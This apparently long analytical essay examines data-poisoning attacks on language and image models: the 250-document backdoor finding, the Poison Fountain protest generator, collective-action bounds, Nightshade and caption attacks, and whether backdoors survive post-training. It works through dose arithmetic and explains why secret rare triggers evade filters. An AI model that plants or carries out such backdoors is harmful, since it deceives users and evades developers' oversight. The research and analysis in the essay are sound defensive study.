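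Nolan (2025), in Fortune's AI newsletter, wrote that a few hundred documents can poison "even the biggest AI models", but explained that the result was a backdoor. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* went furthest, claiming that 250 files can make advanced models "collapse instantly", though it mentions the trigger a few lines later. The models tested weren't advanced and didn't collapse, and the backdoor took a good part of the training run to appear.

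Other coverage was better. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gave the range of models tested, although it also used the phrase "regardless of model size". Malwarebytes, a security company, wrote that the documents were enough to "compromise the AI and affect its output", which is close to the wording in the SoylentNews essay. But Malwarebytes also explained that the fault appeared only after the trigger and that popular chatbots run on much larger models than those in the study. Its statement is fair in that context, but is easy to mistake for a claim about general damage when repeated on its own.

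Supporters of Poison Fountain need the study to show that a few hundred documents can make a model worse in general. A website of unclear authorship that promotes Poison Fountain includes the study in a timeline and says it shows that a few hundred documents can introduce vulnerabilities or "significantly reduce model quality". The study supports the claim about vulnerabilities for the models it tested, but it provides no support for the claim about quality and some evidence against it. When Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with a clean one on eight standard benchmarks, no score differed by more than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues got a similar result with far more poisoned documents. Their 4-billion-parameter models, pretrained with about 500,000 of them, averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 for a clean model.

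Poison Fountain's supporters could fairly reply that both teams designed their poison to leave ordinary behaviour alone. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the kind of damage that Poison Fountain is after. They corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens, trained matched clean models and compared the two on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

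Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

The simplest theory gives *a* = 2. Training on clean data brings the model to the point where its penalty on clean text is lowest. A small share of poison shifts where training ends by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near a smooth minimum the penalty rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and Halder and colleagues hypothesise that rare but influential training examples make the real problem less smooth than the theory assumes. They tested larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did, so the formula may not hold at the tiny shares that protesters reach.

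To the extent that this relationship holds, it works against Poison Fountain, because a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share of a growing corpus and so does less damage. If the exponent *a* were 1, ten times as much clean text would cut the damage to about a tenth, and if it were 2, to about a hundredth. By contrast, adding clean text made almost no difference to backdoors within the range researchers have tested.

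Protesters may already have enough documents to implant a backdoor, since the count of about 50 that survived FineWeb's filters covers only one archive and a handful of websites. But all 250 documents in the study taught the same response to the same keyword, and Poison Fountain's documents share no keyword.

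## Why an uncoordinated crowd differs from a single attacker

The number of poisoned documents is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the documents all train the model toward the same behavior. Ten thousand documents that pair the same keyword with the same response give a model 40 times as many examples of that pairing as the 250-document experiments did. If each of the ten thousand contains a different mistake, the training data contains only one example of each.

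A single attacker can easily make all the poisoned documents agree, because one person decides what goes into them. A crowd has to organise that agreement, and protesters mostly haven't. For example, one Poison Fountain document gives the wrong radius for the Earth, while another reports on a baseball team that doesn't exist.

### The theory of algorithmic collective action

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large a coordinated group has to be to change what a model learns. The paper is about gig workers and platform users who want better treatment from an algorithm, and it calls its approach "decidedly not adversarial", but the mathematics applies equally well to a backdoor.

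In their model, a company trains a classifier, which assigns a label to each input. A group of people, the collective, controls a share of the training data. Its members all add the same signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a CV, and attach the same target label. The collective succeeds on a new input if adding the signal makes the classifier return the target label. Its success rate *S*(*α*) is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which this works, and the theorem gives a minimum for it:

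*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*) ÷ *α*) × *Δ* × *ξ* − *ε* ÷ (1 − *ε*)

- *α* is the collective's share of the training data.
- *ξ* is an upper limit on the share of clean data that already contains the signal.
- *Δ* measures how strongly clean data points away from the target label. For each input containing the signal, subtract the target label's probability in clean data from that of the most probable label. *Δ* is the largest difference. It is 0 if the target is already the most probable label everywhere and close to 1 if clean data almost always favours another label somewhere.
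- *ε* measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, for which *ε* is 0.

In the proof, the best possible classifier returns the target label for an input that contains the signal if the collective's examples of that input outweigh the lead that a rival label has in the clean data. The term with *Δ* and *ξ* limits how often the collective's examples can fail to outweigh that lead.

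### The same share with two different results

Suppose a collective controls one document in a million, and the classifier is the best possible. In a corpus of 30 billion documents, or roughly 30 trillion tokens, the collective controls 30,000 documents.

The collective's members first choose an invented phrase that appears in one clean document per billion, and *Δ* has its worst value, 1. The middle term is then 999,999 × 1 × 0.000000001, or about 0.001, so the collective succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Only 30 clean documents contain the phrase, compared with 30,000 of the collective's.

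Now suppose they write about inflation instead, which appears in one in a thousand clean documents, and *Δ* is 0.9. The middle term is about 900, so the guaranteed minimum success rate is −899. A success rate can't be negative anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The comparison in the proof shows that the collective fails, which the missing guarantee alone does not. The collective has 30,000 documents about inflation, against 30 million clean ones. If both sets are spread over the topic in the same way, the best classifier keeps the ordinary answer wherever its probability in the clean data exceeds that of the collective's answer by more than about 0.001, which is nearly everywhere.

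Hardt and colleagues also rearrange the theorem to limit the critical mass, the smallest share that achieves a chosen success rate. To guarantee 90 per cent, the collective needs at most about 300 documents for the invented phrase and about 270 million for inflation. (That 300 is close to 250 is a coincidence, because it depends on the frequency assumed for the phrase.)

### Where a language model may not fit the theory

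If the phrase never appears in clean data, *ξ* is 0 and a minimum of one document should be enough for any share above zero. But Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few. The theorem assumes a company that knows the distribution of its data exactly, whereas a real model retains a pattern only if it appears often enough in the training data. The theory therefore helps to explain why unrelated clean text does so little to stop a backdoor, but it can't predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

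The allowance for imperfect learning has a related problem. Hardt and colleagues measure *ε* across the whole data distribution. By that measure, a classifier trained only on the clean data falls short by at most *α*, which is one in a million in these examples. The theorem would therefore still guarantee nearly complete success with the invented phrase, even though that classifier has learned nothing from the collective. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is close to the best possible on inputs that contain the signal, not just on average. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem with a different *ε* term but defines *ε* in the same way, so its version has the same problem. The two versions agree when *ε* is 0, as in the examples above. The problem matters for language models because a model can perform very well on average without learning anything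 from a few hundred documents out of billions.

A classifier also returns only the most probable label, while a chatbot usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities. This difference slightly favours the protesters, because a falsehood that makes up a thousandth of the evidence about inflation would never change the classifier's answer but might turn up in roughly one chatbot answer in a thousand.

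Rarity doesn't always help as much as the theory implies. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues on agents, an ordinary-looking file path worked far better as a trigger than a rare string. The theory also describes a company that trains once on everything it receives. A frontier developer filters its data first and, after training on it, trains the model further on other data. *α* therefore has to be the share that remains after filtering.

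### Tests on classifiers and language models

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to label each CV with up to ten IT skills. The collective's signal was a small dash after every 20 words. When its members could change both text and labels, they consistently controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 CVs, less than 0.5 per cent of the training data.

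Members who could change only the text had to alter about 10 per cent of the CVs with the target label, and even then they couldn't reliably make that label the model's top choice. Protesters who write web pages are closer to the position of members who could also change the label, because they write both the context and the words that follow it.

The researchers also gave some of the other CVs random labels, which made the text-only strategy much more successful. This supports the idea that a collective competes with the strongest alternative in the data.

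All of this concerns a small classifier, which is very different from a chatbot. The 250-document experiments come closer because Souly and colleagues used a rare trigger in language models. They found that extra clean text made little difference. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that poison from different places can add up. They poisoned two successive stages of post-training in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models so that a fixed phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests.

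In the smallest model, an attack on the second stage alone had to poison 2 per cent of that stage's data to succeed completely. When the researchers also poisoned 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples in the first stage, using the same phrase, poisoning 1 per cent or less of the second stage's data was enough for nearly complete success. Protesters can't normally reach post-training data, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that the theory of collective action doesn't transfer directly to poisoning in successive stages. But the experiment shows that small amounts of poisoned data can combine in a modern language model if they teach it the same thing.

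### Mistakes and rival groups

The original theory assumes that every member follows the instructions. Karan and colleagues added a second source of altered data, which could be a rival group or careless members of the same one. If the first group has a share *α*₁ and the second *α*₂, and *ε* is 0, the minimum for the first group becomes

*S*(*α*₁) ≥ 1 − (*α*₂ ÷ *α*₁) × *ω* × *Δ*₂ − ((1 − *α*₁ − *α*₂) ÷ *α*₁) × *ξ* × *Δ*

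where *ω* is the share of the second group's data that contains the first group's signal, and *Δ*₂ is the same gap as before, measured in the second group's data. If the two groups' material doesn't overlap, *ω* is 0 and the new term disappears. The second group then does nothing to obstruct the first, but nothing to help it either.

Overlap can sharply reduce a group's success, as Karan and colleagues showed with the same collection of CVs. Members were supposed to insert a curly bracket after every 20 words, but some used a different character and a random label. As these mistakes became more common, the success rate of a group with 0.5 per cent of the data fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 60. The rate fell much less when members made a mistake in the text but attached the right label.

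A group with 0.25 per cent of the data and a 10 per cent error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40 per cent error rate. The training set had 20,000 CVs, so the smaller group had about 45 correct ones and the larger group about 60. The larger group did worse despite having more correct examples, so its mistakes must have hurt its results.

Groups with different aims can also undermine each other. According to Karan and colleagues' summary, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that two groups that used the same signal for different labels both became much less successful. In one case this happened even though the groups used different characters, perhaps because the model treated the characters as similar. Protesters who published conflicting falsehoods about the same museum could expect the same problem.

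*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to any number of groups, but says its bounds still need exhaustive experiments. Real groups also don't know how often their signal appears in a company's data, so *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives a minimum level of success that a group can calculate from its own data.

A group can need a large share of the data to have a guarantee of success. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) describes a test, using datasets of 500,000 to two million records, in which a single group had no guarantee below about 6 per cent of the data. The guarantee reached its maximum at about 16 per cent. A group might well succeed with less, but it couldn't know that in advance.

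### Could Poison Fountain's errors add up to a habit?

Poison Fountain's errors rarely repeat word for word, so under the theory each one counts as a separate collective with a single document. On any common subject, clean text overwhelms that document.

Documents with no wording in common can still teach the same rule. In one sample that Zhang and colleagues read, a program checks whether a value exists and then does the opposite of what it should. If the generator often reverses checks like this, thousands of different programs could teach a model to do the same, and a search for repeated strings would not find the pattern.

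The trigger for a habit of reversing checks would be code that has just checked whether a value exists, which is common in clean code. Suppose 100,000 Poison Fountain programs reach a training set, 66.5 per cent are faulty, as in the samples that Zhang and colleagues read, and a tenth of the faulty programs reverse a check. That makes 6,650 bad examples. If 100 million clean files contain a correct check, they outnumber the bad examples by about 15,000 to one, and the model would rarely reverse a check. All these figures except the fault rate are invented, but the conclusion would hold unless there were far fewer clean examples.

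A habit of reversing checks is more plausible in a little-used programming language, where there are fewer correct examples. It could also form if Poison Fountain's programs have a recognisable style, because the model might then learn that programs in this style reverse their checks. The style would act as a trigger, confining most of the damage to requests that resemble Poison Fountain's documents, and ordinary users might never notice.

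To test for a habit, researchers would first need to sort a large sample of the errors by type and by what precedes them. The categories that Zhang and colleagues report, such as misused programming interfaces and broken logic, are too broad for this. The researchers could then train otherwise identical models on Poison Fountain's output, on the same documents with the errors corrected, and on versions in which the error types vary at random.

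The first model would show good evidence of a habit if it made Poison Fountain's typical mistakes more often than the others, including in unfamiliar programs, and got worse as the dose increased. If it made them only in response to prompts in Poison Fountain's style, the result would be closer to a backdoor. A lower average score on programming tests wouldn't be enough to show a habit, because scattered damage could also cause it.

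The habit would also need time to form, and any of Poison Fountain's frequent new versions could change the mix of errors.

### What coordination gives away

The easiest way to coordinate a crowd is to ask everyone to post the same page, but deduplication removes most of the copies. A thousand people who posted the same text could therefore contribute only one document. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study did not have this problem because they shared a keyword and a behaviour but otherwise differed.

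Recruiting a crowd in public also reveals the trigger phrase to developers, who can then discard every document that contains it. The rarity that makes a trigger powerful also means that this filter removes few clean documents. If the phrase appears in one clean document per billion, developers lose only 30 out of 30 billion, whereas discarding every document about inflation would remove 30 million.

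A small group that keeps its phrase secret is much harder to detect than a public campaign, because developers must pick the phrase out from countless innocent ones that also appear a few hundred times in a large corpus. Artists who agree to attack one concept face the same trade-off. They strengthen the attack by concentrating their images, but they also reveal to developers which concept to check.

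Poison Fountain is at the other extreme. Its errors have so little in common that they are hard to find, but also unlikely to reinforce each other. Developers can still block its own address, or request thousands of samples and train a filter on them. The filter would catch pages from websites that forward crawlers to the service, but only if the output has a consistent style.

The service has a central point of control. If its developer changed the generator to teach one association, every participating website would start serving it, without the owners' agreement and perhaps without their knowledge. The owners would have no instructions to misremember, so the mistakes that hurt the groups in Karan and colleagues' experiments would rarely occur. The number of participating websites would then matter much more than it does now. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence that the developer has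 done this.

### Does a targeted attack need a crowd?

A few committed people could probably supply the targeted dose for a simple backdoor on their own. Hardt and colleagues argue that a lone individual has almost no influence over a model, but their theory assumes that each person contributes one data point. On the web, one person can publish thousands of pages, and a single generator could produce the roughly 25,000 that a simple backdoor would need in the middle scenario.

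More participants would still help get the pages collected. Common Crawl captured about 85 pages a month from the Nepenthes tarpit. If a tenth of such captures survived filtering, one website would take almost two and a half years to supply 250 documents. Many independent websites would supply them faster and be harder to block, but a handful of people could each run several.

A crowd is also difficult to motivate. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining a collective costs each person *c*, and that people who stay out still receive a fraction *γ* of the benefit. A self-interested person then joins only if

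*S*(*α*) > *c* ÷ (1 − *γ*)

An opponent of AI gains just as much from a damaged model no matter who damaged it, so *γ* is close to 1 and the success required to justify taking part is impossibly high. People who take part presumably have other reasons, such as deterring crawlers or making a public statement, neither of which depends on everyone choosing the same target.

"Crowd-scale poisoning" is therefore a misleading name for the threat that the 250-document study describes, because a simple backdoor may need neither many people nor much material. A crowd would be most useful for degrading a model generally, which takes an enormous amount of material, but protesters are nowhere near that amount. Introducing an error about an obscure museum might take only a few dozen pages. Anyone who warns of a mass movement planting backdoors should explain what it could do that a few people with a secret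 phrase could not.

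## Image generators and poison aimed at single concepts

A picture of a dog altered with Nightshade still looks like a dog to people, but an image generator that trains on it learns something closer to a cat. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in latent diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. A separate component, the feature extractor, converts each picture into a compact set of numbers, its features, and the generator learns which features go with which words. Nightshade changes the pixels slightly so that the dog's features come out close to a cat's. The caption still correctly says "dog", so someone who checked the pair would find nothing wrong.

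An attacker could also caption a picture of a cat "dog". Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that this works too, but takes many more images. One reason is that the mislabelled pictures differ in pose, background and lighting, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's images for one concept all pull the model towards nearly the same features. Artists working separately would get this benefit only if their copies of the program used the same wrong subject for a given word.

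### Corrupting one prompt with 100 images

The researchers trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also continued training three already trained generators, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, each on 100,000 new pairs of pictures and captions (the paper's appendix gives 50,000). They tested 121 concepts, 91 of them common objects and 30 art styles. An automatic classifier labelled each poisoned model's pictures, and the attack's success rate was the percentage that showed the wrong subject. Separately, 185 people judged how well pictures matched their prompts.

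The best-known result is that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a prompt in SDXL. The table gives the classifier's success rates for SDXL, for the poisoned concept and for others at increasing distances from it. Distance is how far apart two concepts are in the model's text encoder, the part that processes the prompt.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range (average) | 100 images | 200 images | 300 images |
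|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 100 poisoned images, the damage affected about 18 closely related concepts almost as strongly as the target. When the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", for example, the model also failed on prompts for a dragon and for a castle in *The Lord of the Rings*. A user therefore can't avoid the fault just by choosing a synonym. Nearly all the other concepts were unaffected, since their scores of a few per cent on this measure also occur in unpoisoned models through ordinary mistakes.

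This is targeted corruption, and the evidence for it is much stronger than any Poison Fountain has offered. But the attackers in these experiments put every poisoned image straight into the training set. The 100 images were 0.1 per cent of the new images, which is a large share for one subject among thousands.

### Poisoning many concepts at once

Many targeted attacks together can also degrade a model generally. When Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of unrelated concepts in one SDXL model, its output got worse even for prompts they had not targeted. On a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, a clean model scored 0.33, a model with 250 poisoned concepts scored 0.24, and one with 500 scored 0.21. Pictures of pure random noise scored 0.20.

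The dose was large, though. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images, a fifth of a training set that also has 100,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues note that traditional poisoning attacks need close to 20 per cent of the training data. On these figures, their method needs less than that to attack a single prompt, but about the same share to damage the whole model.

Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, offer an explanation for the collapse that treats words and visual features as two networks of points the generator has to match up. A single poisoned concept puts one match in the wrong place, and the model can learn the exception. When many concepts are wrong in different ways, the matches conflict so badly that no practical model can learn them all. The model instead learns something like an average of them, which corresponds to no meaningful picture. They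 prove that their measure of this difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a real model collapses once the difficulty is high enough, and support this with experiments on models trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ones.

Their experiments also show that the stealthier Nightshade-style images have to poison more concepts than mislabelled images to do the same damage. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) looks for ways to plant many backdoors in one generator without causing the collapse. A covert attacker would want to avoid the collapse because it is easy to see. For the same reason, a company would be unlikely to release a model that protesters had caused to collapse in training.

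### A common concept and a rare one

The number of poisoned pictures an attack needs depends more on how many training pictures relate to the targeted concept than on the size of the whole training set. When Shan and colleagues added clean pictures related to a concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose in proportion, averaging about 2 per cent of the related clean pictures.

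Nightshade targets an ordinary word such as "dog", so every clean picture of a dog in the training data counteracts the poison. The 250-document backdoor had little clean data to counteract it, because its keyword appeared in almost no clean text.

Shan and colleagues counted how many captions in LAION-Aesthetics, a public collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, contain a given word and how many are related to it in meaning. The second count fits the 2 per cent rule better, because clean pictures of puppies also help to protect the concept "dog" from poisoning.

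| | "Night" | "Alien" |
|---|---|---|
| Captions containing the word | 1.3 million (0.22%) | 52,000 (0.0087%) |
| Captions related in meaning | 10.1 million (1.69%) | 72,000 (0.012%) |
| Poisoned images needed, at 2% of related captions | 203,000 | 1,440 |

A small group of artists could supply 1,400 pictures, which is only 0.00024 per cent of the collection. Supplying 200,000 pictures of night scenes would take a very large campaign. However, the rule comes from a much smaller training set, and nobody has tested whether it holds at 600 million pictures.

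Rare concepts are vulnerable only if someone targets them. Before Nightshade's release, an artist told the news agency AFP, in a report that TRT World carried, that the tool would have a noticeable effect if artists put enough poisoned images "into the wild". Suppose they post two million, the middle estimate for altered images posted since 2024, and a developer collects all of them alongside 600 million clean ones. If the artists' subjects follow the same distribution as everyone else's, every concept has one poisoned picture for every 300 clean ones, or 0.33 per cent. "Alien" has fewer clean pictures than "night" but proportionally fewer poisoned ones, so it is no easier to corrupt. Raising the ratio of poisoned to clean pictures to 2 per cent for every concept would take 12 million altered pictures.

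Artists' subjects don't follow that distribution. About 624,000 captions in the collection are related to "dragon", so by the rule, poisoning that concept would take about 12,500 pictures. If more than one in 160 of the two million altered pictures showed a dragon, there would be enough to poison the concept. If the developer collected only a tenth of the altered pictures, the proportion would have to be one in 16. Protest images are therefore most likely to affect popular subjects in digital art, even without any agreement among the artists.

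The figure of 100 images is much less alarming by the same arithmetic, because it applies to a training round with 100,000 new pictures. If a developer drew those at random from a pool of 600 million, the pool would need about 600,000 altered dragon pictures for 100 to appear in the sample. A developer who collected new pictures mainly from artists' portfolios would be far more exposed.

### Captions and filters in current practice

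Early image generators learned from the captions that accompanied pictures on web pages. Many developers now use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text about them, to produce new captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveys the documentation of 13 well-known generators released up to October 2024. The developers of three, including SDXL and FLUX, disclose nothing about the source of their pictures or captions. The developers of nine of the other ten say they use pictures from the internet. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every generator with documented training data has used machine-written captions.

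Recaptioning defeats plain mislabelling, because the captioning model replaces the word "dog" in the caption of a cat picture. It would presumably also weaken Kudurru, the network that can send scrapers different pictures from the ones they requested. Recaptioning doesn't stop Nightshade, according to Wu and colleagues, because Nightshade's pictures look like what their captions describe and the alteration doesn't carry over to the captioning model. Filters that discard pictures that don't match their captions have the same weakness. Shan and colleagues tested one and found that it was much better at catching mislabelled images than Nightshade images.

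The greater difficulty for protesters is that Nightshade has to be computed for a particular feature extractor. Shan and colleagues reported in 2023 that poison made with one of their four models still worked most of the time on the others. Wu and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, wrote in 2025 that such images are "likely to have low impact on other models". Both can be true if the four models in the first study were unusually alike. Stable Diffusion's extractors, at least, are related, since the 2.x models all use one encoder and SDXL uses a retrained encoder of the same design. Artists can't know which extractor a current commercial generator uses, so the high success rates on SDXL are a poor guide to how well their poison would work on that generator.

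Wu and colleagues therefore studied a different attack, which alters a picture so that the captioning model describes it wrongly. It worked on all three open captioning models they tried. Generators trained on the resulting pairs of pictures and captions produced the wrong subject 94 to 99 per cent of the time, for example sunflowers in response to "cow". The attack also worked on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73 per cent of the time. One captioning model may supply captions for several generators, so an attack on it could affect them all. Most developers in the survey used public captioning models, which are easier to study than a secret feature extractor. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports a single alteration, covering about 1.2 per cent of a picture, that made captioning models write a chosen caption in 94 to 96 per cent of tests.

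Poison can also reach the models that developers use to match pictures with text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that such a model, trained on 400 million pictures of which 1,000 (0.00025 per cent) were poisoned, misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. But each attack targeted one particular picture, and a filter built on such a model could misjudge a few pictures and still stop nearly all the poison.

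Trainers normally resize and crop pictures to a standard format, which may disturb such fine alterations. Wu and colleagues found that simple transformations disrupted most of their own captioning attacks, but that an attacker who expected the transformations could design around them. Trainers who use a licensed picture library avoid artists' websites, although contributors could still upload altered pictures to the library.

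Many developers start from an existing generator instead of training a new one. Each round of training is then smaller, so a given number of poisoned pictures has more influence, but the developer can choose the pictures more carefully and can go back to the earlier model. Some of the later training uses people's choices between pairs of pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on those choices in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but an artist who only posts pictures online cannot contribute choices to the training data.

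### Detecting and removing the alterations

Developers have several ways to clean or discard pictures they suspect have been altered. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, but not Nightshade. They added random noise to protected pictures, enlarged them with an ordinary upscaling program and trained a generator on the results to copy the artist's style. In the median case, crowd workers preferred these copies to ones made from unprotected art over 40 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean that the protection made no difference. The Chicago team responded with Glaze 2.1. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team claimed that the new version was more resistant to such methods and that cleaning lowers the quality of the pictures, but *GLEAN* also reports promising results in removing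 the new version's alterations. LightShed, which TU Darmstadt announced in 2025, works on Nightshade as well. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it suppresses a picture's content to bring out the pattern of the alteration, scores how likely it is that the picture has been altered, and subtracts its estimate of the pattern. TU Darmstadt's announcement gives an accuracy of 99.98 per cent for detecting Nightshade.

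Even if all of LightShed's mistakes were clean pictures wrongly flagged, a developer would lose only about one picture in 5,000. LightShed may well be less accurate on pictures that websites have compressed or that a future version of Nightshade has altered. But Hönig and colleagues point out that the artist has to act first. A picture already in an archive keeps its old protection, and a developer can wait for a detector that beats it.

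Whether poisoning has failed depends on what the artist wanted. If a developer detects an altered picture and discards it, the poison does no damage, but an artist who wanted to stay out of the training set has succeeded. If the developer removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway, the artist has achieved neither aim. Wu and colleagues expect artists and developers to keep countering each other's methods, making training on scraped images more expensive, which for many artists would be a reasonable goal in itself.

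The researchers in these studies trained or retrained all the damaged generators themselves, and none of the studies documents a released model that artists' pictures have harmed. Anecdotes on Reddit mostly suggest that the protection fails. Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts in pro-AI and mixed communities about removing, bypassing or training on altered pictures, and 14 of them reported a removal tool, code or a training test in which the protection failed. One post claimed that new generators learn from altered pictures without trouble. These posts come from people who have taken a side in the argument, and a failed test on a hobbyist's computer is weak evidence about a commercial generator. Comparing successive versions of a released generator would give more useful evidence. If Nightshade were working, pictures of subjects that artists often draw, such as dragons, and of closely related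 subjects should get worse, while pictures of less popular control subjects, such as chairs, should stay the same.

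## What later training removes, and how damage would be found and repaired

A fault planted in pretraining still has to survive post-training, which uses examples much closer to what users type than web pages are. Post-training can weaken the fault, hide it or make it more apparent.

If a model has learned to favour one brand of kettle, each post-training example that gives a balanced answer to a shopping question makes that preference slightly less probable. The model's response to a secret trigger phrase isn't corrected this way, because none of the examples contain the phrase, so it changes only as a side effect of other adjustments. Post-training hides a fault when it makes the fault too improbable to appear in tests but leaves traces of it in the parameters. It can also bring out a fault that seemed absent, because some faults appear only when a model holds a conversation or issues a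 command, and a pretrained model, which only continues text, may not yet be able to do either.

### Following poison through post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data survives in a finished chatbot. The 250-document study borrowed their gibberish backdoor. The table compares their experiments with two studies from 2026. All results are for a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent, and those from the two later studies are for the largest model.

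| | Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion | 2.6 to 52 billion | 100 billion in most runs |
| Poisoned share of tokens | 0.1%, and less for gibberish | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.1% in most runs |
| Planted behaviour | Four, including gibberish after a trigger | Preference for one brand over a rival | Harmful action by an agent after a trigger |
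| Measure | Triggered answers that are gibberish | Comparisons in which the favoured brand is more probable | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
| Before post-training | Examples only | 71.5% (clean model: 52.5%) | 30.2% |
| After post-training | Up to 100% | 54.0% (clean model: 51.3%) | 92.7% |

Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted four behaviours in separate models. Triggers set off three of them: writing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt (which could expose private instructions) and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for certain products and false facts, needed no trigger. The researchers then trained the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, and on people's choices between pairs of answers.

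Every poisoned behaviour except compliance with harmful requests persisted through later training. The gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens (one million tokens) were poisoned, and it was about as strong at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

The failure of the harmful-request backdoor is less reassuring than it sounds, because post-training did not remove the models' reaction to the trigger. A safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones, but the trigger still changed their answers drastically, often into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request, in which case post-training explains less of the backdoor's failure.

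In Graf and colleagues' experiments, post-training removed most of the planted preference. It consisted only of instruction tuning, which is training on written examples of good answers. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, the largest model's shift towards the favoured brand fell from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6, and the smallest model's fell from 18.6 to 7.4.

After tuning, the dose made little difference. The largest model had a shift of 2.3 points at a poisoned share of 0.001 per cent, almost the same as with a hundred times as much poison. At this low dose, the shift showed no clear trend with model size. Each score is based on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of brands, so a difference of a point or two may be noise. When the poisoned text had no labels marking it as a conversation, the largest model ended with no measurable preference for the favoured brand (a shift of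 −0.3 points).

Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Before post-training, their 4-billion-parameter models performed the planted action on an average of 30.2 per cent of prompts, but the three training runs ranged from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent. Instruction tuning raised the average to 92.0 per cent, and two further stages left it almost unchanged. The researchers explain the rise by saying that the pretrained model had learned the association but not the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. With the rare-string trigger, the success rate rose from 0.4 per cent after pretraining to 13.1 per cent after instruction tuning, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have found almost nothing.

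### Why the studies disagree about size

When Hu and colleagues used the ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose with the agent's size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in larger ones. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models generally kept less of the planted preference.

The most likely reason is the kind of behaviour that was planted. Ordinary conversations contain many opinions, comparisons and cautious answers, which can correct a bias between two brands. Clean training data contains few or no examples that contradict a link between a particular trigger and a harmful command. If larger models learn more from each example, they would lose the brand bias more readily but retain the link between the trigger and the command better.

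That explanation doesn't account for every result. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also planted preferences, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the preferences persisted, with no clear trend by model size. Their poison covered 100 different comparisons, with 40 training questions for each, whereas Graf and colleagues trained each model on 40 questions and answers about a single pair of brands. A preference may persist better if the model learned it from more varied text, but neither study tested this.

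The measures also differ in a way that makes Hu and colleagues' results look stronger. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

so a behaviour that appears in only 2 per cent of attempts has a 48 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 32. The 92.7 per cent result corresponds to 50.9 per cent of single attempts, and the 10.5 per cent result for the rare string corresponds to 1.8 per cent.

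Graf and colleagues' measure would miss a behaviour that appears in one attempt in fifty, because it only records which of two answers is more probable. Hu and colleagues defend their own measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to take over a computer, but it fits protesters less well if they want the public to see a worse product, because that requires a fault that appears often in ordinary use.

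Neither study used a model close to frontier size. Hu and colleagues' trend is well supported only at the 0.1 per cent dose, where they averaged three runs. They also did single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and different amounts of clean text. With the rare string, the success rate was 0.6 per cent in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest.

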